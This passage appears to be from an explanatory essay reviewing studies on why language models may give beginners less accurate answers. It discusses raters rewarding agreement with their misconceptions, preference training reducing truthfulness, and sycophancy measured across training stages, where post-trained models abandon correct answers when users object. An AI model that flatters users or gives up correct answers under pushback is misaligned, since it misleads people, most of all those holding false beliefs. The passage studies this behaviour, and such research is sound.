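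The labels helped much less in supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on selected example conversations. They raised the average score there by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues think this is because the examples were already good. The mixture formula also predicts a small gain when the writers hardly differ, because a label then carries little information.

This is good evidence that models can learn to write better or worse according to a signal of quality, but it is less clear which signals they respond to. The ratings combined style with factual accuracy, so a model could have learned to associate clumsy prose with mistakes. Cui and colleagues also selected the best of all five labels at test time, which may not always have been "high". A stronger test would score each label separately and check whether accuracy falls steadily from "high" to "low".

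The labels could also be tested on beginners' questions. If badly written questions get worse answers because the model infers that the text is low quality, adding the "high" label should narrow the gap between answers to well and badly written questions. If the model instead infers what the user knows, the label should improve answers to both kinds of question about equally. None of these experiments varied the quality of the question.

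### Raters who know less

The gap might also begin in post-training if, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggested, raters reward answers that match their own misconceptions. This could teach a model to use its estimate of a user's competence to give beginners worse answers, even if it doesn't imitate the prompt.

Training on human ratings would teach a model to mislead beginners in particular only if raters with misconceptions mostly judged beginners' prompts, as they would if they wrote the prompts themselves. Suppose a rater who knows the truth prefers the true answer 90% of the time, while one with a misconception prefers it only 30% of the time. If 20% of raters have the misconception and developers assign raters to prompts at random, the true answer wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of comparisons, so a model trained to please these raters should give it to everybody. If only raters with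 the misconception judged beginners' prompts, the true answer would win just 30% of those comparisons, and the model could learn to recognise such prompts and give the false answer.

Several studies have looked for parts of this process. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed which features of a response predict that people will prefer it, including whether it is truthful and whether it agrees with the user's stated or implied beliefs. Such an analysis can show that raters like agreement, but to support the theory it would also have to show that raters who know less reward agreement with falsehoods more often.

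Preference training can make a model less truthful. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, before and after training on a widely used set of human preferences. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 25%. The models also agreed with stereotypes much more often, which Li and colleagues attribute to raters preferring answers that agree with them.

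Most of both changes came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the answers that raters preferred. This happened before any training that compared preferred and rejected answers. The raters may still be the ultimate cause, because they chose the answers, but the model learned by imitating those answers. Li and colleagues gave the models no information about the user, so they measured a general loss of truthfulness rather than a gap between users.

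*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), a replication study, gives some evidence against the theory. It tested several models with prompts that described the user as very educated or very uneducated. Both descriptions lowered accuracy by about 1% on average, and the difference between them was not significant. If preference training routinely taught models to give uneducated people false answers, a difference would probably have appeared. The theory could still be true of a particular model, such as the Claude model that did so badly after some of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies. The rater explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested its central claim directly.

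### Base models and assistants given the same cues

The most useful comparison would give a base model and its assistant version the same questions, preceded by the same descriptions of the user, and count the correct answers. No published study appears to do this. Fuentes and Mueller made a similar comparison but measured the reading level of the answers.

The nearest evidence on accuracy concerns sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open-weight models at different stages of training, including four base models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions, first without any hint and then after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

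Earlier studies had disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic, partly because they counted how often a model changed its answer. That number depends on how sure the model was to begin with. Suppose a model considers the right answer 8 times as probable as B, and the user's suggestion reduces this to 1.25 times. The suggestion has divided the odds by 6.4. The same suggestion would reduce odds of 98 to 1 in a surer model to about 15 to 1. Neither model changes its answer, but a suggestion that divided the odds by 10 would change the first model's answer and not the second's. Yao, Parihar and colleagues therefore measured the change in the odds itself, as a logarithm:

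push = ln(odds before the suggestion) − ln(odds after it)

where the odds compare the model's own answer with the suggested one. Here, the push is ln 6.4, or about 1.86, for both models.

Every base model changed its answer more after a claim from a professor who specialises in the topic than after one from an unreliable source, and the later versions of each model ranked the sources in the same order. The base models had thus learned from prediction alone how much weight to give a claim based on a short description of its source. This supports the idea that an assistant's estimate of a person's competence can begin in pre-training.

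Its effect here, however, is the opposite of the one that harms beginners. A model that trusts experts more is more easily misled when an expert is wrong. A low estimate of a person's competence can therefore help the model answer correctly, at least when that person suggests a wrong answer. Someone who says "I get these things wrong almost every time, but I think the answer is B" should mislead the model less with a wrong suggestion than a confident professor would.

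Post-training added a different weakness. Yao, Parihar and colleagues responded to models' answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even when the researchers compared answers held with similar confidence. If the objection named another option, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers nearly as readily as low-confidence ones.

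An assistant that gives way when users object could give beginners worse answers without inferring anything about them. People who know a subject well seldom object to correct answers, but people with misconceptions may do so often. If the assistant gives way to both equally, the people with misconceptions will end up with more false answers. Multiple-choice tests that include a biography of an invented user miss this effect because that user never replies.
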